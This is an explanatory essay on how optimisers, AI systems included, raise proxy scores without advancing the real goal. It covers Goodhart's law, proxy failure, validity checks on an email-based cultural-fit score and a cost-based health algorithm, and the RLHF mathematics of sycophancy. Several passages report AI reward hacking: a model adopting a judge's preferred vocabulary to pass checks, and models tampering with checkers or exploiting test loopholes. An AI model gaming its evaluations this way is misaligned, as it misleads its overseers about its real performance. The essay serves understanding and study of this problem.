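# Metric arbitrage: how AI systems given unmeasurable goals come to optimise cheap substitutes

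## Unmeasurable goals and the signals that stand in for them

Companies often give AI systems goals that nobody can measure directly. A video service may want its recommendation system to maximise engagement, meaning viewers' willing and absorbed attention. An employer may want a screening tool to find applicants who will fit the company's culture. Engineers train and judge both systems on things they can count instead, such as minutes watched or phrases in a cover letter. These signals usually accompany the goal, but they can also occur without it and are often much easier to produce that way. A system that searches hard for a higher count will therefore tend to raise it without achieving the goal. The count then goes up while engagement or fit stays the same or gets worse.

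"Metric arbitrage" means raising a score through whichever correlated signal is easiest to improve, instead of by making progress toward the goal the score stands for. The phrase is descriptive and isn't an established technical term.

### From goal to score

The *goal* is what someone actually wants, such as engagement for the video service or cultural fit for the employer. Measurement theorists call this a construct because people infer it from evidence rather than observe it directly. A *signal* is anything observable that correlates with the goal. The video service can observe clicks, watch time and replies, while the employer can observe the wording of applications, the hobbies applicants list and the names of the firms they worked for.

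A signal becomes a *proxy* when someone uses it, alone or combined with others, in place of the goal. Watch time is only a signal while an analyst looks at it out of interest, but it becomes a proxy once the service treats longer watch time as the mark of a better recommendation. The *score* is the number the proxy produces, which training or selection then pushes up, such as the predicted minutes a viewer will spend on a video or a rating from 0 to 100 for each applicant.

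Clicks, watch time and similar counts are often called engagement metrics, which makes them easy to confuse with engagement. Someone who spends an hour on a streaming service without finding anything worth watching adds an hour to the metric but very little to the engagement it is meant to track. Spotify's *proxy metric*, a guide to running product experiments, lists user satisfaction, perceived quality and long-term trust as things that matter but that event logs don't capture clearly.

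An *optimiser* is any process that searches for higher scores. Training is the obvious example, but a system can optimise without learning. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) treats three processes as versions of the same problem: updating a model's parameters, generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, and revising a model's written instructions. By the same reasoning, an employer who invites the top twenty of two thousand applicants to interview is running an optimiser, even if the screening tool never changes, and so is an applicant who rewrites a CV until an online checker gives it a better mark.

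*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the optimiser pushes the score up, and so how far it moves from where it started. Picking the best of a hundred applicants exerts more pressure than picking the better of two. For language models, Wahi measures this distance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old, which is zero when the model gives every output the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities become more different. Distance is an imperfect guide to damage, because a model can move far in a direction where the score stays accurate, or reach a nearby flaw in the score after moving only slightly.

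Wahi reports a case from a production system in which an automated judge, itself a language model, checked whether another model gave acceptable reasons for the defects it identified. A revision of that model's instructions made it adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Goodhart, Campbell and later names

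Researchers in several fields have described this pattern, mostly without reference to one another, and each name for it carries a slightly different claim.

The oldest name in common use for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper as the first to refer to "Goodhart's law".

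In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited empirical observation. The oil shock and the property boom of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for exactly those aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. Part of this may have been statistical, because whatever looks most stable in past data probably owes some of that to luck and will look less stable later even if nobody reacts to the target. Goodhart also points out that people adjust to a target once it affects them, and that the authorities that set it have their own reasons to show that they met it.

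The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships, while Strathern's wording suggests that every measure stops being good once it becomes a target, which is not true.

Campbell's law adds a second kind of damage, which is to the process being measured. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. His example was police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves. Officers under pressure could corrupt the indicator by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which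 improved the rate. They could also corrupt the justice system by offering a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to a stack of unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed. Campbell acknowledged that the evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", but the distinction is still useful for AI systems because a bad metric can change the activity it measures as well as misinform the people who read it, as when a video service that ranks by watch time changes which videos people make.

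*Proxy failure* is a more recent term, from a 2023 paper by Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza that compares cases from economics, education, neuroscience, biology and AI. Its main addition is that a proxy can fail without anyone cheating. Braganza illustrates this with the peacock in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). A large tail may once have been a fair sign of a healthy male. Because peahens preferred large tails, tails grew over the generations until they reduced the fitness they had once signalled, without any peacock intending it. Braganza also argues that an AI system's objective function, the formula that rates its outputs, is by definition a proxy for what people want from the system. He does not conclude that proxies are useless, because other forces can contain the constant pressure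 on them, as when a firm whose internal targets lead to unusable products loses its customers.

Proxy failure means that raising the proxy sets back the goal or leaves it less fully achieved than it could have been. Metric arbitrage refers to how the score was raised. The two often occur together, but a service could in principle raise its score through metric arbitrage for a while and still do its viewers some good.

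In machine learning the usual term is *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists reward gaming, reward overoptimisation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives. This literature makes the problem more precise by distinguishing the true objective, which nobody observes, from the proxy reward that the system maximises, so that researchers can ask exactly how the two diverge. Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as hacking. Under the formal definition that Wang and colleagues take from Skalse and colleagues (2022), optimising the proxy has to make true performance worse. Wahi also counts cases in which the score rises and true performance stays the same. The case of the judge with the preferred vocabulary is reward hacking only under Wahi's definition.

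### Why the comparison with arbitrage

In finance, arbitrage means exploiting differences in the price of the same thing in different places. Similarly, the same score can take different amounts of work to earn. According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because a scoring procedure compresses a complicated judgement into one number, so very different outputs receive the same mark. A valid proof and a fabricated argument that looks like one may both get full marks, but the fabrication takes less work. Optimising only for marks therefore doesn't favour the proof.

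The Soviet factories in Campbell's paper behaved this way. A nail factory made the largest nails when planners judged it by the weight of its output, and the smallest, which were the easiest to produce, when they judged it by the number of nails. Either way, the factory met its target with the least effort it could, and the economy had too many nails of one size and too few of the others.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, put the idea into a formula. In their model a statistician publishes a scoring rule that gives each feature of a person a weight, β. The people it scores can inflate any feature by an amount *a*, at a cost that depends on the feature. They choose the amounts that maximise their score minus their costs. If the cost of inflating a feature is *ca*²/2, where *c* says how expensive that feature is to fake, the best choice is

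*a* = β / *c*

and the score rises by β²/*c*. People therefore inflate a feature more when it carries more weight, and less when it costs more.

A feature that is easy to fake can inflate a score more than one with a greater weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employer's screening tool gives a weight of 1 to enthusiasm for team sports, which is easy to fake (*c* = 1), and a weight of 2 to a record of voluntary work, which is hard to fake (*c* = 20). Applicants will exaggerate their enthusiasm for sports by 1 unit and their voluntary work by 0.1. This adds 1 point to the score for sports and 0.2 for voluntary work, so five sixths of the inflation comes from the feature with half the weight.

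In the model, all of this effort is fake, because the outcome the statistician wants to predict depends on people's true features, which do not change. Real applicants can also actually take up voluntary work, so the formula overstates the problem wherever doing so is possible and not too difficult.

The comparison with finance understates the problem in one respect. When traders exploit a price difference, their buying and selling tends to close it, but exploiting a fixed scoring rule does not reduce the reward for doing so. The thousandth cover letter with the right phrase earns as many points as the first, until someone notices and changes the rule.

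### Cheap to collect, cheap to read, cheap to make

A cheap signal can take the place of the goal at three different points, and "cheap" means something different at each.

Designers can substitute a measure for the goal before any system exists, because the measure is easier to collect. The video service already logs every minute of viewing, whereas asking viewers whether they were glad to have watched takes time and annoys them. There is also a statistical reason. As Spotify explains, monthly retention varies more from user to user than the daily number of sessions, so an experiment needs a larger sample to detect the same effect on it. A team with limited traffic will prefer the daily number, with good reason. After some years, the people involved may forget that they made a choice and mistake the measure for the goal, which management researchers call surrogation.

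This substitution can happen in the learner, the model that works out from past examples what a good case looks like. Several features of the examples may predict the right answer about equally well, and training tends to settle on those that are easiest to detect. Wang and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores a language model's outputs. People regularly favoured an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, which are much easier to detect than sound reasoning. Similarly, if a screening tool learns from past hires and many of them rowed at university, the word "rowing" appears in the text it learns from, but that text doesn't show how they dealt with a difficult colleague.

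Whoever produces the signals can also shift to ones that are easier to produce. Sometimes the producer is the AI system. A language model can produce a longer or more deferential answer more easily than a better-reasoned one, so Wang and colleagues expect optimisation to shift towards such surface features. In other cases the producers are the people whom the system judges. Bjorkegren, Blumenstock and Knight note that decision rules give people an incentive to change their behaviour once they understand how it affects the outcome. This can happen without computers too. In colonial Hanoi, as Braganza recounts in the University of Bonn interview, the French government paid residents for every rat tail they handed in. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably released so that they could breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

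A signal that is easy to collect can still be hard to fake. A university's name on a CV is easy to collect and read, but it takes an applicant years to acquire, so it resists gaming quite well. A screening tool may still rely on it far more than cultural fit would justify. A signal can also become easier to fake while the employer's data and model stay the same. A warm, personal tone in a cover letter used to take some effort, but now anyone with a chatbot can produce one in seconds. Protecting a score against dishonest applicants therefore does not fix what the designer left out or what the model learned.

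### Three kinds of proxy

Proxies also differ in how they relate to the goal. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, distinguishes three kinds as part of a wider argument about when maximising a proxy does harm.

A *subset proxy* depends on only *k* of the *n* features that determine an outcome's true value, usually those that are easy to measure. Neth's example is step count as a proxy for health. An employer who judges cultural fit only by how well new hires get on with their own team is also using a subset proxy if fit includes how they treat customers. Raising such a proxy does improve something of value, but the features it leaves out may get worse.

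A proxy can also include everything that matters but combine it too simply. In Neth's example, the true value is α*x* + β*y*, but nobody knows the weights α and β, so people use *x* + *y*. Suppose that for the video service, a viewer finishing a video counts three times as much as a viewer commenting on it. A video with one finish and five comments is worth 8, and a video with three finishes and one comment is worth 10. Their unweighted sums are 6 and 4, so a service using those sums would recommend the less valuable video.

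A *correlated proxy*, finally, has no value in itself. People care about *x* but measure *y* because they believe the two go together. The rowing applicant is an example, since no employer wants rowing for its own sake. Raising *y* improves *x* only if the two stay correlated when people try to raise *y*.

Machine-learning researchers use a similar but not identical list. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues (2022), who distinguish misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Misweighting is Neth's problem of *x* + *y*. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the intended concept. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as traffic speed on motorways only.

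It is not always obvious whether a proxy is a subset of the goal or only a correlate of it. Watch time is a subset proxy if spending time is part of what engagement consists of. If engagement is purely a state of mind, watch time is only a correlate, and the correlation can be loose because a video may keep playing in an empty room. The answer depends on what the service means by engagement, which many services have never written down.

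## Defining the goal and choosing what to measure

An employer that wants a tool to find applicants who fit its culture must first define fit. It can then list what people would observe in an employee who fits, choose signals from that list, and test whether the signals track the goal. Employers may be tempted to start with the signals because the data already exist. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists in particular tend to treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing, which makes it hard to notice when the two differ.

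In the social sciences, a measurement model is a statistical statement of how observable data relate to something unobservable, such as socioeconomic status. Someone who measures status by recorded income assumes that status is the same as income and that the records are correct. The first assumption fails for an artist with a fortune and a low income. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up wages over a rolling one-month period. A claimant who received £1,000 on both 30 March and 29 April appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and so got too little support. It helps to write the two assumptions down separately because they need different fixes. Counting wages correctly would have helped the claimant, but it would still put the artist in the wrong class.

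### Saying what fit means

Some constructs have several reasonable but conflicting meanings. Jacobs and Wallach expect whoever builds a measure to say which meaning it uses, but they don't require everyone to agree on one before measuring.

An employer assessing cultural fit has to choose between measuring what people believe and measuring what they do. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, distinguish cognitive fit (sharing colleagues' assumptions and values) from behavioural fit (complying with their norms). Colleagues see only behaviour and have to infer assumptions and values from it. They may infer wrongly, because some people pretend to share values they don't hold. Pretending is tiring, though, and often ends with the person either changing their mind or leaving.

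The employer also has to say whom the new hire should fit in with. The company may not have a single culture, and its departments may not match the groups people actually work in.

An employer may not want as much cultural fit as possible. *The New Analytics of Culture* (Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2020) summarises several relevant studies. In one, fit went with career success on average, but people with strong ties inside one close-knit group benefited from being misfits. In another, of 117 remote software teams, diverse ideas made a team more likely to meet its milestones in the middle of a project but less likely to meet them early and late in the project. An employer that wants fit because it expects better work should therefore write down "better work" as the goal and treat fit as one possible route to it.

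Suppose the employer decides that people fit if they share their colleagues' view of how to work and behave in ways those colleagues accept. It could then expect such people to give similar answers to a questionnaire about values, describe the firm's unwritten rules accurately, pick up the way others write, and stay at the firm. Each of these signs can have another cause. For instance, people stay in jobs they dislike when there is no other work nearby. Several signs appear only after someone has joined, so a tool that screens applicants has to predict them from a CV or cover letter.

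### A score built from email

Srivastava and colleagues chose to measure how people write. Surveys rely on what employees report about themselves and on categories that researchers picked in advance, and employers can't repeat them every week. Email accumulates in the course of ordinary work. The researchers obtained 10.24 million messages that 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology company exchanged between 2009 and 2014.

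They sorted the words into 64 categories from a standard dictionary, the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, to capture style more than subject matter. The categories include pronouns, negations, swear words and words about family. Two engineers discussing the same fault will use the same technical terms, but one may swear and the other may not.

For each employee and month, the researchers calculated what share of the words sent fell into each category *l*, giving a distribution *O* (outgoing), and did the same for the words received, giving *I* (incoming). Cultural fit, CF, is high when the two are alike:

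CF = −log JS(*O*‖*I*)

JS(*O*‖*I*) = ½ KL(*O*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*I*‖*M*), where *M* = ½(*O* + *I*)

KL(*O*‖*M*) = Σ *O*(*l*) log₂ [*O*(*l*) / *M*(*l*)], summed over all categories

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance that Wahi uses for language models. Here it measures how far each distribution is from *M*, the average of the two. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of those two distances. It ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The negative logarithm turns a small divergence into a high score.

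Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two categories and an employee's incoming words are split equally between them. If her own words are split 80 to 20, the divergence is about 0.073 and her score is 2.6. If she moves to 60 to 40 without changing what she thinks about anything, the divergence falls to 0.007 and her score rises to 4.9.

She should fit in with the people who write to her, so the comparison is with them rather than with the company as a whole. This lets the sales team and the engineers each have their own habits.

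### Testing the score

Jacobs and Wallach combine checks from political science, education and psychology. The checks apply well beyond hiring. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for example, draws on the same framework to examine language models that judge other models' outputs. None of the checks gives a simple pass or fail, because validity is a matter of degree.

A measure should first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Email scores are harder to check this way because fit really changes from month to month. One could instead split a month's messages at random into two halves and compare their scores. The researchers left out any month in which a person sent or received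 fewer than 20 emails, to avoid very small samples.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers all of the goal and nothing else. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the email score leaves out dress, gestures and other behaviour outside email. They also found that swear words contributed most to the differences between employees, followed by the religion and family categories. They find this reassuring, since firms do differ in how far they tolerate swearing or talk about home. But someone who helps colleagues generously and never swears could still score lower than a bully who swears as much as everyone else.

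How a measure combines its signals also matters. The formula applies the same rule to a mismatch in swearing as to a mismatch in the use of "the" and "a", though colleagues probably care much more about the swearing.

*Discriminant validity* concerns whether the score has picked up something other than how well people fit in. In the *Supplementary Materials for "Enculturation Trajectories"*, managers score higher than other staff, by 0.62 standard deviations in a model covering employees' first three years and by 0.22 in a comparison of leavers with matched colleagues who stayed. Some of this gap may be real, because people who fit in may win promotion. But *Alignment at Work* (Doyle, Srivastava and colleagues, 2017) notes that people in many settings adapt their language more to those with power. The email formula gives the same result whichever side adapts, so a manager whose staff imitate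 her would appear to fit in well even if she didn't adapt her own language.

The results for gender are less stable. Women score 0.20 standard deviations lower than men in the matched comparison and 0.05 higher in the broader model. An employer would need to understand why before relying on the score, or it might indirectly select by gender.

*Predictive validity* is how well a measure predicts outcomes that should accompany the goal but aren't part of the score. The email measure does best on this criterion. Srivastava and colleagues estimated that an employee with low fit, at the 5th percentile, had a 46% chance of dismissal within three years, four times the median employee's chance. An employee at the 95th percentile had a 48% chance of promotion to manager over the same period, 1.5 times the median employee's chance and 2.7 times that of an employee with low fit.

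The supplement reports the same results as hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which an event happens among people still at risk of it. For each additional standard deviation of fit, the rate of promotion was 44% higher. The hazard ratio for dismissal was 0.445, meaning the rate was about 55% lower, although the accompanying text gives 65%. These estimates are based on 118 promotions and 135 dismissals at one firm.

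The score also changed differently over time in each group. Employees who stayed wrote more and more like their colleagues. Those the firm later dismissed started with low scores, which stayed low for the first third of their time there and then fell further. Those who resigned started with scores just like those of the people who stayed, but their scores peaked about halfway through their time at the firm and then declined.

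How fast newcomers adapted mattered at least as much as how well they fit at the start. The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's scores over the first six months. People who began with low fit and adapted quickly had a lower risk of dismissal than people who began with high fit and failed to adapt. Neither starting fit nor early adaptation had a statistically significant link with resignation. But that analysis included only 56 resignations and the estimates pointed in the same direction, so it can't rule out a weaker link.

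The researchers calculated the decline before resignation by averaging over people they already knew had resigned. Some people who stay will also have bad months, so the curve does not show how likely a current employee with a falling score is to resign, and an employer would be mistaken to treat it as a reliable warning.

The results also don't show that writing like one's colleagues protects anyone from dismissal. Srivastava and colleagues point out that unobserved traits could affect both language and success, and that people may write differently because they already expect to do well or badly. For example, an employee who knows that her manager wants to dismiss her may stop joining in the jokes. The researchers also compared each person with their own earlier scores, which removes the influence of fixed traits but not of such expectations.

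### Sharing values and reading colleagues

*Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other, already validated measures of the same thing. *Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016), an earlier working paper on the email study, acknowledges that the researchers had no survey data from the firm, so they could not compare their score with an established questionnaire about values.

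A later study at the same company, *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, by Richard Lu, Jennifer Chatman and colleagues, combined emails with a survey and distinguished two kinds of cultural fit. *Value congruence* is the match between a person's own values and those that prevail in the organisation. *Perceptual congruence* is how well the person understands the prevailing values and norms, whether or not they share them. For example, a newcomer may think constant competition between teams is foolish and still know how much of it colleagues expect.

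Lu and colleagues expected shared values and accurate perception of others' expectations to matter at different moments. They reasoned that people consult their own values when they step back from daily work and consider whether they belong there, but rely on their reading of what others expect in routine exchanges. As expected, shared values were related to whether people chose to leave, and accurate perception was related to whether they matched their peers' language. In their summary of the study, Corritore and colleagues add that shared values were unrelated to job performance, while accurate perception went with better performance but was unrelated to staying.

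A language score therefore measures how well someone picks up and matches their colleagues' norms, but it can miss whether they share their colleagues' values. Suppose one new hire, Amira, picks up the office's norms and writes like her colleagues, but privately dislikes how the firm treats its customers. Another, Ben, believes in the firm's approach but misjudges the tone of half his emails. Amira would score higher, but an employer who wants people who will stay should probably prefer Ben.

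The later decline among people who resigned is consistent with this. In the first study, their language initially matched that of people who stayed and diverged only in the second half of their time at the firm, so a score from the early months would have been little help in predicting who would resign. Their language may have changed because they had already begun to detach.

Doyle and colleagues tried to use the emails themselves to distinguish internalisation, in which newcomers accept the group's norms as their own, from self-regulation, in which they adjust their behaviour to comply. They analysed 407,779 pairs of messages and replies from the same firm. As a sign of internalisation, they estimated how often people used a category of words when the message they were answering did not contain it. As a sign of self-regulation, they estimated how much more often people used it when the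 message did. Someone who writes "we" without prompting may have come to identify with the group, while someone who writes it only after a colleague has done so may be following a cue.

Changes in these two quantities predicted better than chance who would stay, resign or lose their job. The model can also show whether a newcomer is adapting to colleagues or the colleagues are adapting to the newcomer, which the original score cannot. But its estimates of people's beliefs still depend on their words, and a person can say "we" out of habit.

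The last check, *consequential validity*, concerns what happens when people use the measure. Jacobs and Wallach warn, as Campbell did, that a measure can change the thing it measures. When American school districts judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, some teachers narrowed their lessons to what the tests covered. The email study computed its scores from archived messages, so its correlations come from people who were not writing to raise a score. If pay depended on the result, an employee could copy colleagues' swearing and pronouns in an afternoon, which in Hennessy and Goodhart's terms means these features have a very low cost of faking.

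Corritore and colleagues, two of whom designed the email measure, strongly advise against using such measures to select, reward or punish individuals. They argue that average effects across hundreds of people are much easier to estimate than one person's future, and that culture is only one of many influences on performance. They also warn that algorithmic predictions give managers false certainty and can worsen existing bias against women and minorities. Careless use could damage the culture by making employees distrustful. A more basic problem with scoring applicants is that they have no emails with colleagues at the firm.

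### Cost in place of illness

A designer can also choose a label (the outcome a model learns to predict) that doesn't match the goal. The best-known case, from American health care, became public in 2019.

Hospitals and insurers ran programmes that gave extra help to patients with complex health problems, and used predictive models to decide whom to enrol. Jacobs and Wallach, citing an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), report that the designers assumed the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Many of the models measured need by cost. They used patients' past spending on care, which was easy to obtain, to predict their future spending.

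The cost of a patient's care depends on both how ill the patient is and how much care they can get. Suppose, with invented figures, that two patients are equally ill. One lives near a good clinic and receives $12,000 of care in a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and receives $7,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the first patient higher for extra help. More data or a better algorithm would only reproduce this gap more accurately, because the error is in the choice of what to predict.

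In the United States, Black and white patients with similar past needs had very different past costs, which Jacobs and Wallach attribute to structural racism. In the model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for the programmes were Black. Given the country's racial disparities in health, one might have expected Black patients to be over-represented. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in health.

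Jacobs and Wallach use the case to show that ordinary accuracy tests are not enough. A developer who compared predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The content check would have led developers to consider access to care before anyone trained a model. Comparing the scores with race would have revealed a pattern that illness could not explain. Comparing them with patients' actual health, which the model did not use, would have shown that the same score corresponded to different levels of health in the two groups. That last comparison requires assessing health directly, but only for enough patients to see whether the groups differ.

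If the employer trains a screening tool on past hires, it also has to choose a label. It could label as a good fit everyone who stayed for three years, everyone with high performance ratings, or everyone whom interviewers described as a good fit at the time. If the findings from the technology company hold elsewhere, the first label would tend to favour people who share their colleagues' values, and the second would tend to favour people who read their colleagues well. With the third, the tool would learn what interviewers liked. Before training the tool, the employer can check how many of the people who stayed also performed well, and how many in each group the interviewers had described as a good fit. If the three groups differ much, the employer has to reconsider what it meant by fit.

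## Why optimisation favours the cheapest signal

An employer who has defined cultural fit and chosen signals for it still has to predict what an optimiser will do with them. The optimiser may favour a signal because many outputs already carry it, because it takes little effort to produce, or because a network can learn it from few examples. These advantages work through different mechanisms and do not always belong to the same signal.

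### Selecting from what is already there

Suppose a company trains a language model to answer customers' questions and uses a reward model to score the answers. Some answers happen to end with a neat bulleted summary. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition under which training makes a trait like this more common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

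They start from the usual training objective, which is to find the distribution of answers, π, that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model's distribution of answers to a given prompt, and the Kullback–Leibler term is a penalty for moving away from it. A larger β weakens the penalty, so β measures optimisation pressure. (Hennessy and Goodhart use the same letter for the weight of a feature.) The solution is

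π_β(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *y* is an answer, *r*(*y*) is its reward, exp(*u*) means e to the power *u*, and *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this idealised kind invents nothing. It takes the answers that the starting model could already give and multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows with its reward.

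Now let *g*(*y*) be any trait of an answer, for instance 1 if it ends with a summary and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 gives the change in the trait's average:

E_β[*g*] − E₀[*g*] = Cov₀(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

E₀ is an average over the starting model's answers, and E_β is an average over the optimised model's. Cov₀ is the covariance under the starting model. It is positive if answers with the trait tend to have a higher exp(β*r*), negative if they tend to have a lower one, and zero if the two are unrelated. The formula follows because the new average of *g* is E₀[*g* exp(β*r*)]/*Z*. Subtracting the old average, E₀[*g*], gives (E₀[*g* exp(β*r*)] − E₀[*g*] E₀[exp(β*r*)])/*Z*, and the numerator is the covariance of *g* and exp(β*r*).

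Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers have a summary, and a summary adds 0.5 to an otherwise equal reward. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of answers with a summary by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Their share rises to 0.3 × 1.65 / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7), or about 41%. At β = 4, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.39, and the share rises to about 76%.

This calculation doesn't include the company's goal of helping customers. It uses only the starting model, the reward and the pressure, so it would give the same 76% whether summaries helped customers, bored them or misled them. A capable model may reason about how its answers will be scored, but a trait can spread without such reasoning or any intent to deceive.

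For a yes-or-no trait with starting share *p*, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap between the average exp(β*r*) of answers with the trait and of answers without it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when almost no answers have the trait or almost all do, so selection can't change a trait's share much unless the starting model's answers vary in that trait. This gives common traits an early advantage. Suppose that 2% of the answers contain careful reasoning, that the reward model adds twice as much reward for it as for a summary, and that the two occur independently.

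| Pressure β | Answers with a summary | Answers with careful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | 76% | 53% |
| 8 | 96% | 98% |

At β = 1, the share of answers with summaries has risen by 11 percentage points and the share with careful reasoning by only 3, although the reward model scores reasoning higher. At β = 8, nearly every answer has both. Selection therefore has no built-in bias against quality. If quality raises the reward and an answer can have both traits, enough selection pressure will produce both.

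Picking the best of *N* outputs has a similar effect without any training. For each answer, let *U*(*y*) be the probability that another answer from the starting model earns no more reward than *y*. This is the answer's rank, from 0 to 1. Theorem 3 gives the change in the trait when someone draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward:

E_*N*[*g*] − E₀[*g*] = *N* × Cov₀(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1))

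An answer wins if the other *N* − 1 all rank below it, which happens with probability *U*^(*N*−1), and any of the *N* answers could win. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. If tiny random differences break the ties in the example, an answer with a summary beats every answer without one, so the winner lacks a summary only when all *N* answers do. The share of winners with a summary is 1 − 0.7^*N*, or 51% for the best of two, 76% for the best of four and 97% for the best of ten.

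Best-of-*N* depends only on the order of the rewards. If a summary added 0.01 to the reward instead of 0.5, the best of four answers would still have a summary 76% of the time, while training at β = 4 would raise the share of answers with summaries only from 30% to 31%. Other differences between real answers usually outweigh such a small bonus. But when a screening tool scores applicants almost equally, a tiny bonus for rowing can decide who gets the interview.

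More pressure can also reverse the direction of change. In a construction that Shapira and colleagues use, all answers with a trait earn 1, while answers without it earn 0 except for a rare few that earn much more. Suppose the trait is having a summary, and one in a hundred answers without a summary earns 3. At β = 1, the share with a summary rises from 30% to 49%, because answers with a summary score far higher on average. At β = 4, it falls to 1.4%, because the rare answers worth 3 now outweigh all the others. If those rare high scorers are exploits, this effect harms the company. A test under light pressure can therefore wrongly predict the direction of change under heavier training.

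The theorem is exact for an ideal optimiser, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates one. Their experiments on sycophancy gave results in the direction the theorem predicts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test environment in which models can earn reward by tampering with the problem or its checker. A smaller model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. A larger model from the same family learned to cheat only after fine-tuning on examples that included cheating, but its cheating rate then peaked much higher, at about 96%. This fits the theorem's requirement that a trait be present before selection can spread it.

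However, a trait that is more common at the start does not always take over sooner. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes. It defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Some models that cheated more at the start reached onset later. The order of the problems, the number of answers sampled per problem and the learning rate all affected the timing, which also varied by chance between runs with identical settings.

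The simulator learns these dynamics from a few small runs and lets success on one problem change behaviour on others, whereas the theorem treats each prompt separately. It predicted the median onset under new settings with a relative error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with those settings. The covariance shows where an ideal optimiser will end up, but predicting when a shortcut will take over also requires knowing the details of the training.

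### Effort goes where it earns most

Selection explains how a high-scoring trait spreads, but not why superficial traits often score well relative to the effort they take. Economists studied this problem in employment contracts long before reward models existed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication and concentrate on the basic skills tested. Earlier models of incentives mostly gave the worker a single task, so they could represent only the supporters' argument.

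In the main version of the model, the worker divides effort among tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. An hour spent on one task therefore makes an hour on any other harder on the worker. The worker doesn't mind working up to some limit, and so still puts in some effort for a fixed wage. The employer can add a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder neglects these entirely. Their Proposition 1 states that the best contract then has no bonus. If there is any bonus for finishing on time, only hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job is worthless. With a fixed wage, the builder is still willing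 to work a comfortable number of hours and has no reason to refuse the homeowner's preferred split between speed and care. A penalty for finishing on time does no better, since the builder then neglects speed entirely. The result holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

Suppose that a point of real quality takes 4 hours of work, a point of surface signal takes 1 hour, and the score counts both equally. Twenty hours of work can then produce 5 points of quality or 20 points of surface signal, so anyone who works only for the score will choose surface signal and produce no quality. To make quality the better choice, the score would have to give it more than four times the weight of surface signal, which requires an evaluator who can tell the two apart. If a new tool reduces the time for a point of surface signal to six minutes, the required weight rises to more than forty times.

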